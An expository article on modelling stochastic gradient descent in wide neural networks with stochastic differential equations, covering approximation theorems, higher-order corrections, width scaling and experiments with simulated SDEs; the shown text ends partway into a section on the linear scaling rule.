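# Stochastic differential equations as models of how wide neural networks train

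## Gradient noise, Brownian motion and network width

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. At each step it draws a few training examples at random, computes how the network's error on them depends on each weight, and moves the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the error. Because the draw is random, the weights follow a random path. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) describes a continuous path that noise disturbs at every instant. Since 2015 theorists have used SDEs to model SGD, because an equation is often easier to analyze than a long series of steps. Modeling SGD this way is more complicated for very wide networks, because the width affects how much of the noise remains.

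### The network and its training

A two-layer network takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns

f(x) = (1/N) ∑ᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to N.

Each term of the sum is a neuron. Neuron i computes the weighted sum wᵢ·x of the input's entries, applies the activation function φ, and multiplies the result by its output weight aᵢ. The width N is the number of neurons, and θ denotes all the weights. Without φ, the output would be a linear function of x at any width. Some activation functions, such as tanh, are smooth. The very common ReLU, max(0, z), is continuous but has a kink at z = 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1.

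The loss L(θ) measures the average error over the data, for instance half the average of (y − f(x))², where y is the correct answer for x. Plain gradient descent replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ) again and again, where η is the learning rate. The full gradient ∇L needs every training example at every step. SGD uses the average gradient over a random batch of B examples instead. Yu and Spiliopoulos (2020), in *Normalization effects on shallow neural networks and related asymptotic expansions*, write out the updates for a batch of one. With the factor 1/N in the output they are

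aᵢ ← aᵢ + (η/N) (y − f(x)) φ(wᵢ·x)

wᵢ ← wᵢ + (η/N) (y − f(x)) aᵢ φ′(wᵢ·x) x

Every neuron's update contains the same error y − f(x), so one unusual example pushes all the neurons at once. The second line also contains the slope φ′, which for ReLU jumps between 0 and 1 as wᵢ·x changes sign. The main limit theorems of Yu and Spiliopoulos assume a bounded, infinitely differentiable activation, so they do not cover ReLU, which is neither.

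Gradient noise is the difference between the batch gradient and the full gradient. Its average is zero, and its covariance matrix Σ(θ) depends on the weights θ. Under squared loss, for instance, the noise disappears when the network fits every example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero. For examples drawn independently, Σ is inversely proportional to the batch size B.

### From a random walk to an SDE

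Suppose a walker on a line moves a distance √h left or right, with equal probability, every h seconds. After time t the walker has made t/h moves, each with variance h, so the position has variance t whatever the value of h. As h shrinks to zero, the walk becomes Brownian motion, W(t). This is a continuous path whose change over any time interval is Gaussian, has variance equal to the interval's length, and is independent of the earlier path. If the moves had length h instead of √h, the total variance would be t·h, which vanishes in the limit. This is the case for SGD, because its steps are proportional to η.

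An SDE adds a systematic motion to the random one:

dX = b(X) dt + s(X) dW.

The function b is the drift, which gives the average velocity, and s is the diffusion coefficient, which sets the strength of the noise. To simulate the equation, the Euler–Maruyama method cuts time into pieces of length h and computes

Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ + b(Xₖ) h + s(Xₖ) √h Zₖ,

where the Zₖ are independent standard Gaussian variables. Li, Tai and E (2015), in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms*, run this recipe in reverse: they start from the discrete steps of SGD and look for an SDE whose discretisation resembles them. One step of SGD changes θ by −η∇L(θ) plus a random vector with covariance η²Σ(θ). With h = η, the drift has to be −∇L, and s√η has to equal η√Σ, where √Σ is a matrix square root. The result is

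dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(ηΣ(θ)) dW,

and k steps of SGD correspond to the time t = kη.

The learning rate stays in the equation because one unit of time contains 1/η steps, each contributing a variance of η²Σ, for a total of ηΣ. As η goes to zero, the noise term vanishes and leaves gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). The SDE therefore describes SGD at a small but positive learning rate, keeping the leading random correction that gradient flow drops. Matching the mean and covariance of a single step does not by itself prove that the SDE approximates SGD. Real gradient noise need not be Gaussian, and SGD and the SDE are driven by unrelated sources of randomness, so only their distributions can be close, not their individual paths.

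### A noisy pull towards a point

The SDE that theorists of SGD meet most often is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process,

dX = −cX dt + s dW,

with constants c and s. The drift pulls X towards zero with a strength proportional to its distance, and the noise keeps knocking it away. From a starting point x₀, X has a Gaussian distribution at every later time, with mean x₀e^(−ct) and variance (s²/2c)(1 − e^(−2ct)). The process never comes to rest, but its distribution settles down to a fixed variance of s²/2c.

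Li and colleagues give an example with one weight and two training examples, whose losses are (θ − 1)² − 1 and (θ + 1)² − 1. The average loss is θ² and the full gradient is 2θ. Picking one of the two examples at random adds noise of +2 or −2, so Σ = 4 everywhere and the SDE is dθ = −2θ dt + 2√η dW. The SDE's long-run variance is η. A direct calculation for SGD itself gives η/(1 − η), which is nearly the same when η is small. In a simulation starting from θ = 1 with η = 0.005, the mean and spread over 5,000 runs agreed well with a slightly refined version of the SDE. By Li and colleagues' formula, the average descent dominates the noise for about the first 264 steps, after which the weight mostly fluctuates around the minimum.

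Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derive the same process near a minimum of a general loss under four assumptions. The gradient noise must be Gaussian, which is plausible when a batch averages many examples, and its covariance must be roughly constant in the region where the weights move. The learning rate must be small enough for a continuous-time approximation, and the loss must be close to quadratic. If A is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives at the minimum, the long-run covariance V of the weights then solves AV + VA = ηΣ. Since Σ is proportional to 1/B, V is proportional to η/B, so doubling the batch size has the same effect on V as halving the learning rate. Mandt and colleagues warn that early training, when SGD is still far from a minimum, often violates these assumptions.

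### Two limits, and which one wins

A small learning rate lets us approximate the sequence of training steps by a continuous path, and a large width lets us approximate the list of neurons by a distribution. Renumbering the neurons leaves f unchanged, so the output depends only on how many neurons have weights near each possible value. We can picture each neuron as a dot at the position (aᵢ, wᵢ), with mass 1/N. As N grows, the dots merge into a probability distribution ρ, and the output becomes the average of a φ(w·x) over ρ. Training changes ρ over time. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that, in a suitable scaling, a partial differential equation for ρ captures SGD on a two-layer network. Such work usually takes both limits together. For example, *Mean-Field Analysis for Learning Subspace-Sparse Polynomials with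 Gaussian Input* (2024) defines its dynamics by letting the step size go to zero and the number of neurons go to infinity.

Whether the noise persists as N grows depends on how the learning rate η scales with N. In the updates above, the factor 1/N means that one step moves a neuron by roughly ε = η/N. The neuron needs about 1/ε steps to travel an appreciable distance, and by the same count as before, the noise it accumulates along the way has a variance of order ε/B. If η stays fixed while N grows, ε goes to zero and the noise averages out, but if η grows in proportion to N, ε stays constant and the noise remains.

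In *Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for SGD in Wide Neural Networks*, De Bortoli, Durmus and colleagues (2020) make η proportional to N^β, with β from 0 to 1. For every β below 1, the limit is noiseless. At β = 1, it is a McKean–Vlasov equation, an SDE for one neuron whose coefficients depend on the distribution of all neurons. When β is below 1, the noise can shrink slowly as N grows. At N = 10,000 and β = 1/2, its standard deviation is still a tenth of what it is at β = 1. The proof concerns a continuous-time model in which each neuron has its own independent Brownian motion, whereas in SGD all neurons share the noise of the same batch.

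The order of the limits matters for the same reason. If ε goes to zero first, at a fixed width, the N neurons follow gradient flow, which remains noiseless as N increases. But an infinitely wide network still evolves at random if N goes to infinity first with ε fixed. The claim that noise disappears in wide networks is therefore incomplete without specifying how the learning rate depends on the width.

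### Dividing by N or by √N

The factor 1/N in front of the sum is the mean-field scaling, and the main alternative is 1/√N, the kernel scaling. At the start of training the output weights are random with mixed signs, so the sum of N terms has a size of about √N. Dividing it by √N gives a random, approximately Gaussian initial output of order one, while dividing by N gives an initial output that shrinks to zero as the network widens.

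The larger difference appears during training. Yu and Spiliopoulos treat the general factor 1/N^γ, with γ between 1/2 and 1, and let one unit of training time stand for N steps. For values of γ strictly inside this range they set the learning rate proportional to N^(−2(1−γ)). Extended to the two ends, the rule gives a rate proportional to 1/N for the kernel scaling and a constant rate for the mean-field scaling. Counting powers of N then shows how far each neuron moves:

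- **Kernel scaling.** One step moves a neuron by an amount of order N^(−3/2), so N steps move it by about 1/√N. The weights barely change, but the N small changes add up, and the output still changes by an amount of order one. Because each weight stays so close to its starting value, the output is nearly linear in the weights. Training then amounts to regression with a fixed kernel, a function of two inputs that determines how a correction at one of them alters the output at the other.
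- **Mean-field scaling.** One step moves a neuron by an amount of order 1/N, so N steps move it by an amount of order one. Neurons can travel far and line up with directions that matter in the data. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, call this feature learning and contrast it with the "lazy" training of the kernel regime.

In the infinite-width limit, the network's behavior does not change smoothly as γ goes from 1/2 to 1. Yu and Spiliopoulos proved that for every γ strictly between these values, the weights keep their initial distribution and the output follows a deterministic equation with a fixed kernel. At finite width the change is more gradual. In their experiments on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), training and test accuracy rose steadily as γ increased from 1/2 to 1.

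### Other SDEs for neural networks

Some well-known SDEs for neural networks describe how signals change across the layers of an untrained network, so "time" is the layer index rather than the training step. *The Neural Covariance SDE* (Li, Nica and Roy, 2022) studies deep networks with random weights, where each layer adds a fluctuation of order 1/√N in a network of width N. When the depth is proportional to the width, these fluctuations accumulate into an SDE for the covariances between the signals of different inputs. *On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks* (Hayou, 2022) also derives an SDE, but keeps the width fixed as the depth grows, in a network where each layer adds a small random change to the previous one. In both papers the randomness comes from the initial weights, and the equations contain no learning rate, batch or loss.

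Mean-field Langevin dynamics is more closely related and does describe training, but with Gaussian noise that the experimenter adds on purpose. Huang and Deng stress that this noise has the same strength in every direction, while the noise of SGD depends on the data and the current weights and is usually much stronger in some directions than in others. Results about one do not automatically apply to the other.

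### Where the SDE models came from

The idea of replacing a noisy algorithm with a continuous equation is much older than deep learning. In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro showed that a procedure with noisy measurements and shrinking steps can still converge to the target point, and a large literature on stochastic approximation followed. Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, describe its typical result as a law of large numbers, in which the algorithm follows a noise-free ordinary differential equation. Researchers in that field knew that small deviations from this equation behave like an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, but they used this mainly to estimate rates of convergence and did not treat the SDE as a model of the algorithm in its own right.

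Two groups took that step independently in 2015. Li, Tai and E allowed the noise to vary with the weights and used the SDE to tune learning rates and momentum. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei derived a similar equation but worked mostly with constant noise. They developed the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck picture further in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016) and in their 2017 paper. Both 2015 derivations were heuristic. A proof for losses that are averages over finitely many examples followed in 2017, under strong smoothness conditions. A year later, Li and colleagues relaxed several of these conditions and extended the result to more general losses and to SGD with momentum.

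## What it means for an SDE to approximate SGD

SGD moves in discrete steps, an SDE moves continuously, and their randomness comes from unrelated sources. A claim that one approximates the other therefore has to specify which quantities agree, how closely, and for how long. The standard answer comes from the 2018 theorems of Li and colleagues, which compare averages over many runs within a fixed span of training time and bound the difference by a power of the learning rate.

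One small example will serve throughout, because we can solve it exactly. It has a single weight θ and two equally likely training examples, with losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)². (Up to a constant, these are half the losses of the earlier two-example problem.) The full gradient is θ, the gradient noise is +1 or −1, and Σ = 1 everywhere. One step of SGD with a batch of one is

θ ← (1 − η)θ ± η,

where a fair coin decides the sign.

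### Matching one step

Take an SDE of the form dθ = b(θ) dt + √η s(θ) dW and let it run for a time η, the counterpart of one SGD step. Write Δ for the change in θ over the step and E for an average over the noise. For SGD,

E[Δ] = −η∇L and E[ΔΔᵀ] = η²(∇L∇Lᵀ + Σ).

For the SDE,

E[Δ] = ηb + ½η²(b·∇)b + O(η³) and E[ΔΔᵀ] = η²(bbᵀ + ssᵀ) + O(η³),

where O(η³) stands for a remainder of at most a constant times η³. The term (b·∇)b is the rate at which b changes along its own direction. It appears because the drift of the SDE keeps changing during the step, while SGD uses the gradient at the starting point for the whole step.

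Choosing b = −∇L and ssᵀ = Σ makes the means agree up to an error of order η² and the second moments up to an error of order η³. This gives the equation of the previous section, dθ = −∇L dt + (ηΣ)^½ dW, which in the example is dθ = −θ dt + √η dW. Over one step, the SDE takes the mean from θ to e^(−η)θ and SGD takes it to (1 − η)θ, a difference of about ½η²θ.

Products of three components of Δ are of order η³ for both processes, whatever the shape of the gradient noise. A coin flip and a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance are therefore interchangeable at this level of accuracy. Boffi and Slotine (2018), in *A Continuous-Time Analysis of Distributed Stochastic Gradient*, justify Gaussian noise in the individual SGD steps by assuming large batches. The approximation theorems do not need that assumption and hold even for a batch of one.

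### Averages and paths

Fix a time span T and let θₙ be the weights after n steps of SGD. A process X is a weak approximation of order k if, for every test function g, there is a constant C that does not depend on η and satisfies

|E g(θₙ) − E g(X(nη))| ≤ C η^k for every n up to T/η.

The test functions must have k + 1 continuous derivatives, and neither they nor their derivatives may grow faster than a polynomial. All polynomials qualify, so the means, variances and higher moments of the two processes approach each other at the rate η^k. The definition does not directly cover the probability that a weight exceeds some threshold, since that is the average of a function with a jump. It also applies to each time n separately, so it does not directly cover quantities that depend on the whole path, such as when a run first leaves a region.

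A strong approximation bounds the distance between the paths, for instance by requiring that the root-mean-square of θₙ − X(nη) be at most Cη^k. If the noise in the SDE is unrelated to the noise in SGD, this fails even in the simplest cases. Long after the start of the example, SGD and the SDE each fluctuate around zero with a variance of about η/2, so the typical distance between them is about √η. At η = 0.1 it is 0.32, although the two variances differ by less than 0.003. Gradient flow, which is at zero by then, is closer to any single run of SGD, at a typical distance of 0.23. A strong result needs a coupling, which is a joint construction of the two processes in which the Brownian motion follows the random draws of SGD. Ankirchner and Perko (2024), in *A Comparison of Continuous-Time Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point to one by Fontaine and colleagues (2021).

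### From one step to T/η steps

The proof of Li and colleagues compares whole runs of SGD and the SDE by comparing single steps. It uses a mixed process that follows SGD for the first m steps and the SDE for the remaining time. This process is the SDE when m = 0 and SGD when m = n, the total number of steps. Raising m by one replaces one step's worth of the SDE with one step of SGD, so the total difference between the two is the sum of the differences made by the n replacements.

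To measure the effect of one replacement, let u(x) be the average final value of g when the SDE starts from x and runs for the time that is left. The effect is then the difference between the average of u after one SGD step and its average after one SDE step, both from the same point. A Taylor expansion of u breaks this difference into moments of Δ. For order k, the proof requires two things:

- The moments of Δ up to the k-th must agree between SGD and the SDE, with an error of at most order η^(k+1).
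- Products of k + 1 components of Δ must themselves be of order η^(k+1).

Each replacement then adds an error of at most K(θ)η^(k+1), where K grows no faster than a polynomial. There are at most T/η replacements, so the total error is of order T/η × η^(k+1) = Tη^k, provided the average of K(θ) stays bounded throughout the run.

For k = 1, the requirement covers only the mean of Δ. The covariance has to be of order η², but it does not have to be correct. This greatly affects what a first-order theorem means, as we show below.

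### The assumptions and their roles

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| Every step draws its examples independently, from the same distribution | The next step depends on the past only through the current weights, so single steps can stand alone |
| The gradient of each example's loss is Lipschitz: a change δ in the weights changes it by at most a constant times the size of δ. The constant may vary between examples but must have finite moments | The SDE has a unique solution, and the moments of SGD stay bounded up to time T |
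| L has three weak derivatives for order 1 and four for order 2, all of at most polynomial growth. Order 2 also needs two continuous derivatives and a Lipschitz ∇\|∇L\|² | Expanding one step of the SDE in powers of η, and differentiating u |
| The test function has k + 1 derivatives of at most polynomial growth | The Taylor expansion of u |
| T is fixed | The number of steps is at most T/η, and the bounds on moments contain factors that grow exponentially with T |

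A weak derivative is a function that can replace the derivative inside an integral. The weak derivative of |θ| is its slope, which has no weak derivative because it jumps at zero.

Li and colleagues regard the Lipschitz condition as the most restrictive. Even a two-layer network with a smooth activation violates it globally, because the gradient contains products of weights and can grow faster than linearly. They suggest two ways to handle this. A local Lipschitz condition is enough if the gradient grows at most linearly. Or, if the weights never leave some bounded region, we can change the loss outside that region without affecting SGD. With ReLU, the gradient can jump at points that training does reach, a separate problem covered in a later section.

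The constant C depends on the test function, T, the Lipschitz constants and the number of weights, but Li and colleagues do not work out how. The theorem therefore gives a separate guarantee for each network width N rather than one that holds uniformly over all widths.

Mollification weakens some of the smoothness conditions by allowing weak derivatives of L in place of some ordinary ones. The proof first replaces each coefficient of the SDE with a weighted average over a ball of radius ε, which makes it infinitely differentiable. It then bounds the error by C(η^k + ρ(ε)), where ρ(ε) vanishes with ε, and lets ε go to zero at a fixed η, so the final equation does not contain ε. Mollification is also meant to handle singular covariance matrices, for which Σ^½ may not be smooth even though Σ is.

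However, smoothing cannot supply bounds that the original function lacks, because C must not grow as ε shrinks, and rounding a kink over a width ε produces a second derivative of about 1/ε. The proof also still requires the gradients to be Lipschitz. For Σ^½, it verifies only Lipschitz continuity and assumes without proof what it needs from the higher weak derivatives. This gap affects Li and colleagues' own second example, a one-dimensional problem in which each loss is ½(H + ξ)θ², where H is a positive constant and ξ is a standard Gaussian draw. Then Σ = θ² and Σ^½ = |θ|, which has a kink at zero. The repair is easy in this case because replacing |θ| with θ, as they do, leaves the distribution of the solution unchanged.

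### The second-order correction

The first-order equation has the right covariance, so only the mean stands in the way of order 2. To cancel the unwanted term ½η²(b·∇)b, we add a small extra drift of −(η/2)∇²L∇L, where ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives. Since ∇|∇L|² = 2∇²L∇L, this equals −(η/4)∇|∇L|², and the equation becomes

dθ = −∇(L + (η/4)|∇L|²) dt + (ηΣ)^½ dW.

The correction leaves the diffusion term unchanged. Perko (2025), in *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization*, traces the correction to numerical analysis, where it is the standard way to describe the error of Euler's method for an ordinary differential equation. It therefore does not arise from randomness. Boffi and Slotine write the equation with the batch size B explicit. The noise is proportional to √(η/B) and the correction does not depend on B, so larger batches reduce only the noise.

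In the example, the corrected drift is −(1 + η/2)θ. Each SGD step multiplies the mean by 1 − η, which is slightly smaller than gradient flow's factor of e^(−η), and the stronger drift makes up most of the difference. With η = 0.1 and a start at θ = 1, the mean after ten steps is 0.3487. The first-order SDE gives 0.3679 and the second-order SDE gives 0.3499.

The average of θ² at time t = 1, again from θ = 1, includes the effect of the noise:

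| | η = 0.1 | η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD (exact) | 0.1678 | 0.1509 |
| Gradient flow | 0.1353 | 0.1353 |
| First-order SDE | 0.1786 | 0.1570 |
| Second-order SDE | 0.1642 | 0.1500 |

Halving η roughly halves the errors of gradient flow and the first-order SDE, and divides the error of the second-order SDE by four, from 0.0036 to 0.0009. Li and colleagues found the same two rates when they ran SGD a million times up to T = 2 on a quadratic loss with several weights.

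The second-order correction can also distinguish algorithms that have the same first-order SDE. Li and colleagues derive SDEs of both orders for SGD with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, and for Nesterov's variant, which evaluates the gradient at a predicted position. When the momentum parameter is constant, the two methods have the same first-order SDE but different second-order SDEs. For a quadratic loss with strong momentum, the second-order SDEs predict faster descent and smaller fluctuations for Nesterov's variant, and simulations showed both effects. When Li and colleagues tuned the momentum separately for each method, the descent rates became nearly equal. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) extended both orders of approximation to adaptive methods such as Adam. For Adam, the result holds only from some positive time onwards,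 because the method's normalisation is singular at the start.

### Why the better equation has a worse long-run variance

The theorems hold for a fixed T and do not cover arbitrarily long training, but in the example we can compute what happens then. If SGD has settled to a variance v, one more step leaves v unchanged, so v = (1 − η)²v + η². Solving for v gives the first row below, and the formula for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process gives the other two.

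| | Long-run variance | η = 0.1 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD (exact) | η/(2 − η) | 0.0526 | 0.3333 |
| First-order SDE | η/2 | 0.0500 | 0.2500 |
| Second-order SDE | η/(2 + η) | 0.0476 | 0.2000 |

The second-order SDE has an error of about η²/2, about twice the first-order SDE's error of about η²/4. This is consistent with its order, which only guarantees an error of at most a constant multiple of η². The first-order SDE is more accurate here than its order guarantees.

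The cause is how the variance changes in a single step. SGD keeps a fraction (1 − η)² of the existing variance and adds η². The first-order SDE keeps e^(−2η), which is slightly too much. It adds only about η² − η³, because the drift already damps the noise during the step. These errors partly cancel. The drift correction fixes the fraction retained but not the shortfall in the added noise, so the errors no longer cancel. A shortfall of η³ per step is within the permitted one-step error, and over 1/η steps it adds up to η².

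We could also correct the noise. An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process with pull c = −ln(1 − η)/η and squared noise strength 2cη/(2 − η) has exactly the same mean and variance as SGD at every step. But no choice of constants makes the shape of its distribution match SGD's. At η = 0.5 the update is θ ← θ/2 ± ½, which maps the interval [−1, 1] onto its left or right half with equal probability, so the uniform distribution on [−1, 1] is stationary. The long-run distribution of each SDE is Gaussian, and the first-order SDE spends about 4.6% of its time outside [−1, 1], which SGD never leaves if it starts inside. When η is small, the weight is a sum of many coin flips of similar size, so its distribution is close to Gaussian.

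### What the noise term adds

Gradient flow is already a first-order weak approximation of SGD. Ankirchner and Perko stress that it remains one after adding almost any diffusion term √η s(θ) dW, as long as s is smooth, has bounded derivatives and grows at most linearly. This follows from the proof above, because order 1 requires only the mean of each step to match. Doubling the noise term in the example would quadruple the long-run variance to 2η, but the equation would still have order 1. A first-order theorem is therefore no evidence that Σ is the right covariance.

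To find out what the right covariance contributes, Ankirchner and Perko compute the leading error itself, the constant c in

E g(SGD) − E g(approximation) = cη + O(η²).

They assume infinitely differentiable coefficients with bounded derivatives. The constant has two parts. The first comes from the missing drift correction and is shared by every first-order model. The second is an integral along the gradient flow path and is proportional to the difference between Σ and the model's covariance, so it vanishes when the model uses the correct Σ.

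Removing one part of an error can increase the total when the parts have opposite signs. If the example starts at θ = 2 with η = 0.1, the average of θ² at t = 1 is 0.5325 for SGD, 0.5413 for gradient flow and 0.5846 for the first-order SDE. Gradient flow descends too slowly, which makes θ² too large, but it also has no noise, which makes θ² too small, and the two errors nearly cancel. The SDE includes the noise but descends just as slowly, so nothing offsets the error from slow descent.

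Ankirchner and Perko analyze this effect in linear regression, where SGD sees fresh data at every step and the test function is the expected loss. They compare gradient flow, an SDE whose covariance is frozen at its value at the minimum, and the SDE with the full Σ(θ). The ranking depends on the batch size B:

- **B below a threshold B₁:** the SDE with the full covariance is the most accurate.
- **B between B₁ and a second threshold B₂:** the SDE with the frozen covariance is the most accurate.
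- **B above B₂:** gradient flow is the most accurate.

The lower threshold B₁ depends only on the distribution of the inputs. With a single input variable, B₁ = (κ − 1)/2, where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. Gaussian inputs have κ = 3, so B₁ = 1. The SDE with the frozen covariance is then more accurate than the one with the full covariance at every batch size above 1. Exponentially distributed inputs have κ = 9, so B₁ = 4. The upper threshold B₂ increases with the share of training that SGD spends fluctuating around the minimum. In one Gaussian test it was 2.9 for T = 0.5 and 8.7 for T = 2, and it reached 88 when SGD started close to the minimum.

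In simulations with at least 100 million runs per setting, the errors followed this ranking, and the second-order SDE was the most accurate in every test. Ankirchner and Perko explain that the ranking does not extend easily to repeated sampling from a finite data set or to non-quadratic losses. Their expansion also does not bound the error at any particular learning rate, so the learning rates people use in practice need separate tests.

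The noise term is much easier to justify when the quantity of interest is the spread of the weights. At t = 1 and η = 0.1, the variance of θ is 0.0462 for SGD, 0.0432 for the first-order SDE and zero for gradient flow. Because the variance is of order η, missing all of it is still only a first-order error under the definition of weak order.

Noise that depends on the weights can determine whether training converges. In the earlier example from Li and colleagues, with losses ½(H + ξ)θ², θ always shrinks to zero under gradient flow. The SDE predicts that the average loss changes in proportion to e^((η − 2H)t), so it grows once η exceeds 2H. A direct calculation for SGD gives a threshold of 2H/(1 + H²). For H = 0.01, the threshold is 0.02 for the SDE and 0.019998 for SGD. A model with the covariance frozen at the minimum does not show this instability, because Σ(0) = 0. Li and colleagues saw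 the divergence in simulations, where a few very large runs dominated the average. In the SDE, almost every individual path still goes to zero. No theorem above covers this case, since it combines a fixed learning rate with unlimited time.

### Shuffled data

All of these results assume independent draws. In practice, training usually shuffles the data and uses every example once per pass, or epoch, before repeating any. The remaining examples then depend on those already used, so the weights alone don't determine the distribution of the next step, and the step-by-step comparison in the proof no longer applies.

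The two-loss example shows how much this can matter. An epoch has two steps, one with each sign, and together they give

θ ← (1 − η)²θ ± η².

The two pushes nearly cancel. If SGD uses a new random order in every epoch, the long-run variance of the weight at the end of an epoch is η⁴/(1 − (1 − η)⁴), which is 0.00029 at η = 0.1, about 180 times smaller than with independent draws. If SGD reuses the same order in every epoch, the weight settles into a deterministic cycle between η/(2 − η) and −η/(2 − η). Cancellation within an epoch is a general feature of shuffling, although a data set of two examples is an extreme case.

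Perko proposes a different driving noise for large data sets. His "epoched Brownian motion" is an ordinary Brownian path during the first epoch, and each later epoch repeats that path with its increments rearranged to represent the new order of the data. Ordinary stochastic calculus does not apply to this process, so Perko uses Young differential equations, which define integrals along sufficiently regular paths without relying on independent increments. The noise strength does not depend on the weights. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, and for learning rates that decay like (1 + t)^(−β) with β between 0 and 1, he proves that the solution converges with probability one. In linear regression, *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement* (2025) identifies the limit as the ordinary least-squares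 estimate, which is where SGD on a finite data set should end up. These results make the equation a plausible model of shuffled SGD, but they do not bound the distance between the two, and Perko leaves a rigorous approximation theory to future work.

### Infinitely many dimensions

Cerrai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Modified Equations for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Infinite-Dimensional Hilbert Spaces*, replace the vector of weights with an element of a Hilbert space, such as a function. They are motivated by inverse problems, such as reconstructing an image from X-ray measurements. In infinitely many dimensions the SDE may not be well defined, because independent noise of equal strength in every direction would have infinite total variance. They show that the total variance is finite if the average squared gradient is finite, and that the SDE then has a unique solution under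 Lipschitz and growth conditions.

Cerrai and colleagues state in their abstract and conclusion that SGD and the SDE differ by order η², but their theorem compares SGD with the Euler–Maruyama discretisation of the first-order SDE at step length η. This discretisation amounts to SGD with its gradient noise replaced by Gaussian noise of the same covariance. The two processes have the same mean and covariance in every step, so they first differ in the third moment, and the summation argument gives an error of order η². In the two-loss example, the discretised equation is θ ← (1 − η)θ + ηZ with a standard Gaussian Z, and its long-run variance is exactly η/(2 − η), the same as for SGD. The error of order η reappears when time becomes continuous. Their experiments are consistent with this. In a quadratic problem with five million runs, they plot the error relative to the exact SDE beside a reference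 line of slope η, and the error relative to the discretised SDE beside one of slope η².

The theorem requires the drift and the diffusion coefficient to have bounded derivatives up to third order, which is more than Li and colleagues require, but its error constant doesn't depend on the dimension. The constant depends only on T, the derivative bounds, the test function and the third moments of the noise. Such a bound could therefore hold uniformly in the network width N, if the derivatives and moments stay bounded as N increases.

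## How well the SDE holds at practical learning rates

The approximation theorems describe what happens as η goes to zero, and nobody has worked out their error constant. They therefore do not guarantee that the SDE is accurate at the learning rates people use, which range from 0.8 to 6.4 in the SGD experiments below. Its accuracy at these rates has to be measured, and it depends on the batch size, the algorithm and the quantity compared.

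### Two sources of error

Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, use noisy gradient descent as an intermediate process between SGD and the SDE. Noisy gradient descent is the discretised SDE from the previous section, which replaces SGD's noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance.

The SDE differs from noisy gradient descent only by the discretisation error, which comes from the length of the steps, and noisy gradient descent differs from SGD only in the shape of the noise. In the two-loss example at η = 0.5, the long-run variance is 0.25 under the SDE and 0.33 under SGD, and the discretisation error accounts for the whole gap.

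Li, Malladi and Arora trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 in three ways to isolate the effect of the noise's shape, each with a learning rate of 0.8 that dropped tenfold at step 24,000. Full-batch gradient descent reached a test accuracy of 75.5%, SGD with a batch size of 125 reached 89.4%, and gradient descent with added Gaussian noise of the same covariance as SGD's reached 89.3%. In this setting, SGD's noise raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and making the noise Gaussian lowered it by only 0.1 points. The experiment does not test the discretisation error, because all three algorithms use the same step size.

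### Simulating the SDE with SVAG

The obvious way to test the discretisation error is to simulate the SDE with many tiny Euler–Maruyama steps. Each of them needs the full gradient and the noise covariance, which is far too expensive for most networks. Li, Malladi and Arora's alternative, stochastic variance amplified gradient (SVAG), needs only ordinary batch gradients. For a chosen whole number l, one step works as follows:

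1. Draw two independent batches and compute their gradients g₁ and g₂ at the current weights.
2. Combine them into g = ½(1 + √(2l − 1)) g₁ + ½(1 − √(2l − 1)) g₂.
3. Move the weights by −(η/l) g.

The two coefficients sum to 1, so the average of g is still the full gradient. Their squares sum to l, so the covariance of g is lΣ. The steps are l times shorter and the noise variance is l times larger, which leaves the product ηΣ in the SDE unchanged. Over l steps, SVAG accumulates about the same mean movement and the same noise variance as one step of SGD. With l = 1, the coefficients are 1 and 0, so SVAG is ordinary SGD.

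Both errors shrink to zero as l grows. The steps become short, and the noise becomes effectively Gaussian because its third moment, summed over l steps, shrinks like 1/l. Li, Malladi and Arora prove that for a fixed η and a fixed time span, averages of smooth test functions under SVAG and the SDE differ by at most a constant times 1/l. The proof assumes an infinitely differentiable loss, which ReLU networks do not have.

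If the accuracy curve stays the same as l increases from 1, the SDE reproduces SGD's accuracy. For PreResNet-32, a 32-layer image network, with a batch of 128 and η = 0.8, the curves for l = 1 to 32 nearly coincided. With a batch of 1,024 and η = 6.4, they converged to a limit that differed from SGD's curve. SVAG also tracked SGD for VGG-16, another image network, and when the learning rate rose and fell during training.

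Even at a batch size of 128, the SDE did not always match SGD. Two networks with GroupNorm, a layer that rescales signals inside the network, became more accurate as l increased on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, so the SDE gave higher accuracy than the SGD it was supposed to describe. Shuffling the data can greatly reduce the noise in a tiny data set, but in a 320-epoch test on CIFAR-10, shuffled and independently drawn batches gave similar accuracy.

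### The linear scaling rule and where it breaks

Multiplying the batch size by r divides Σ by r. If η is also multiplied by r, then ηΣ and the whole SDE stay the same. Under the linear scaling rule, practitioners therefore multiply the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size and keep the number of epochs fixed. This lets them spread large batches over many processors without retuning the learning rate.

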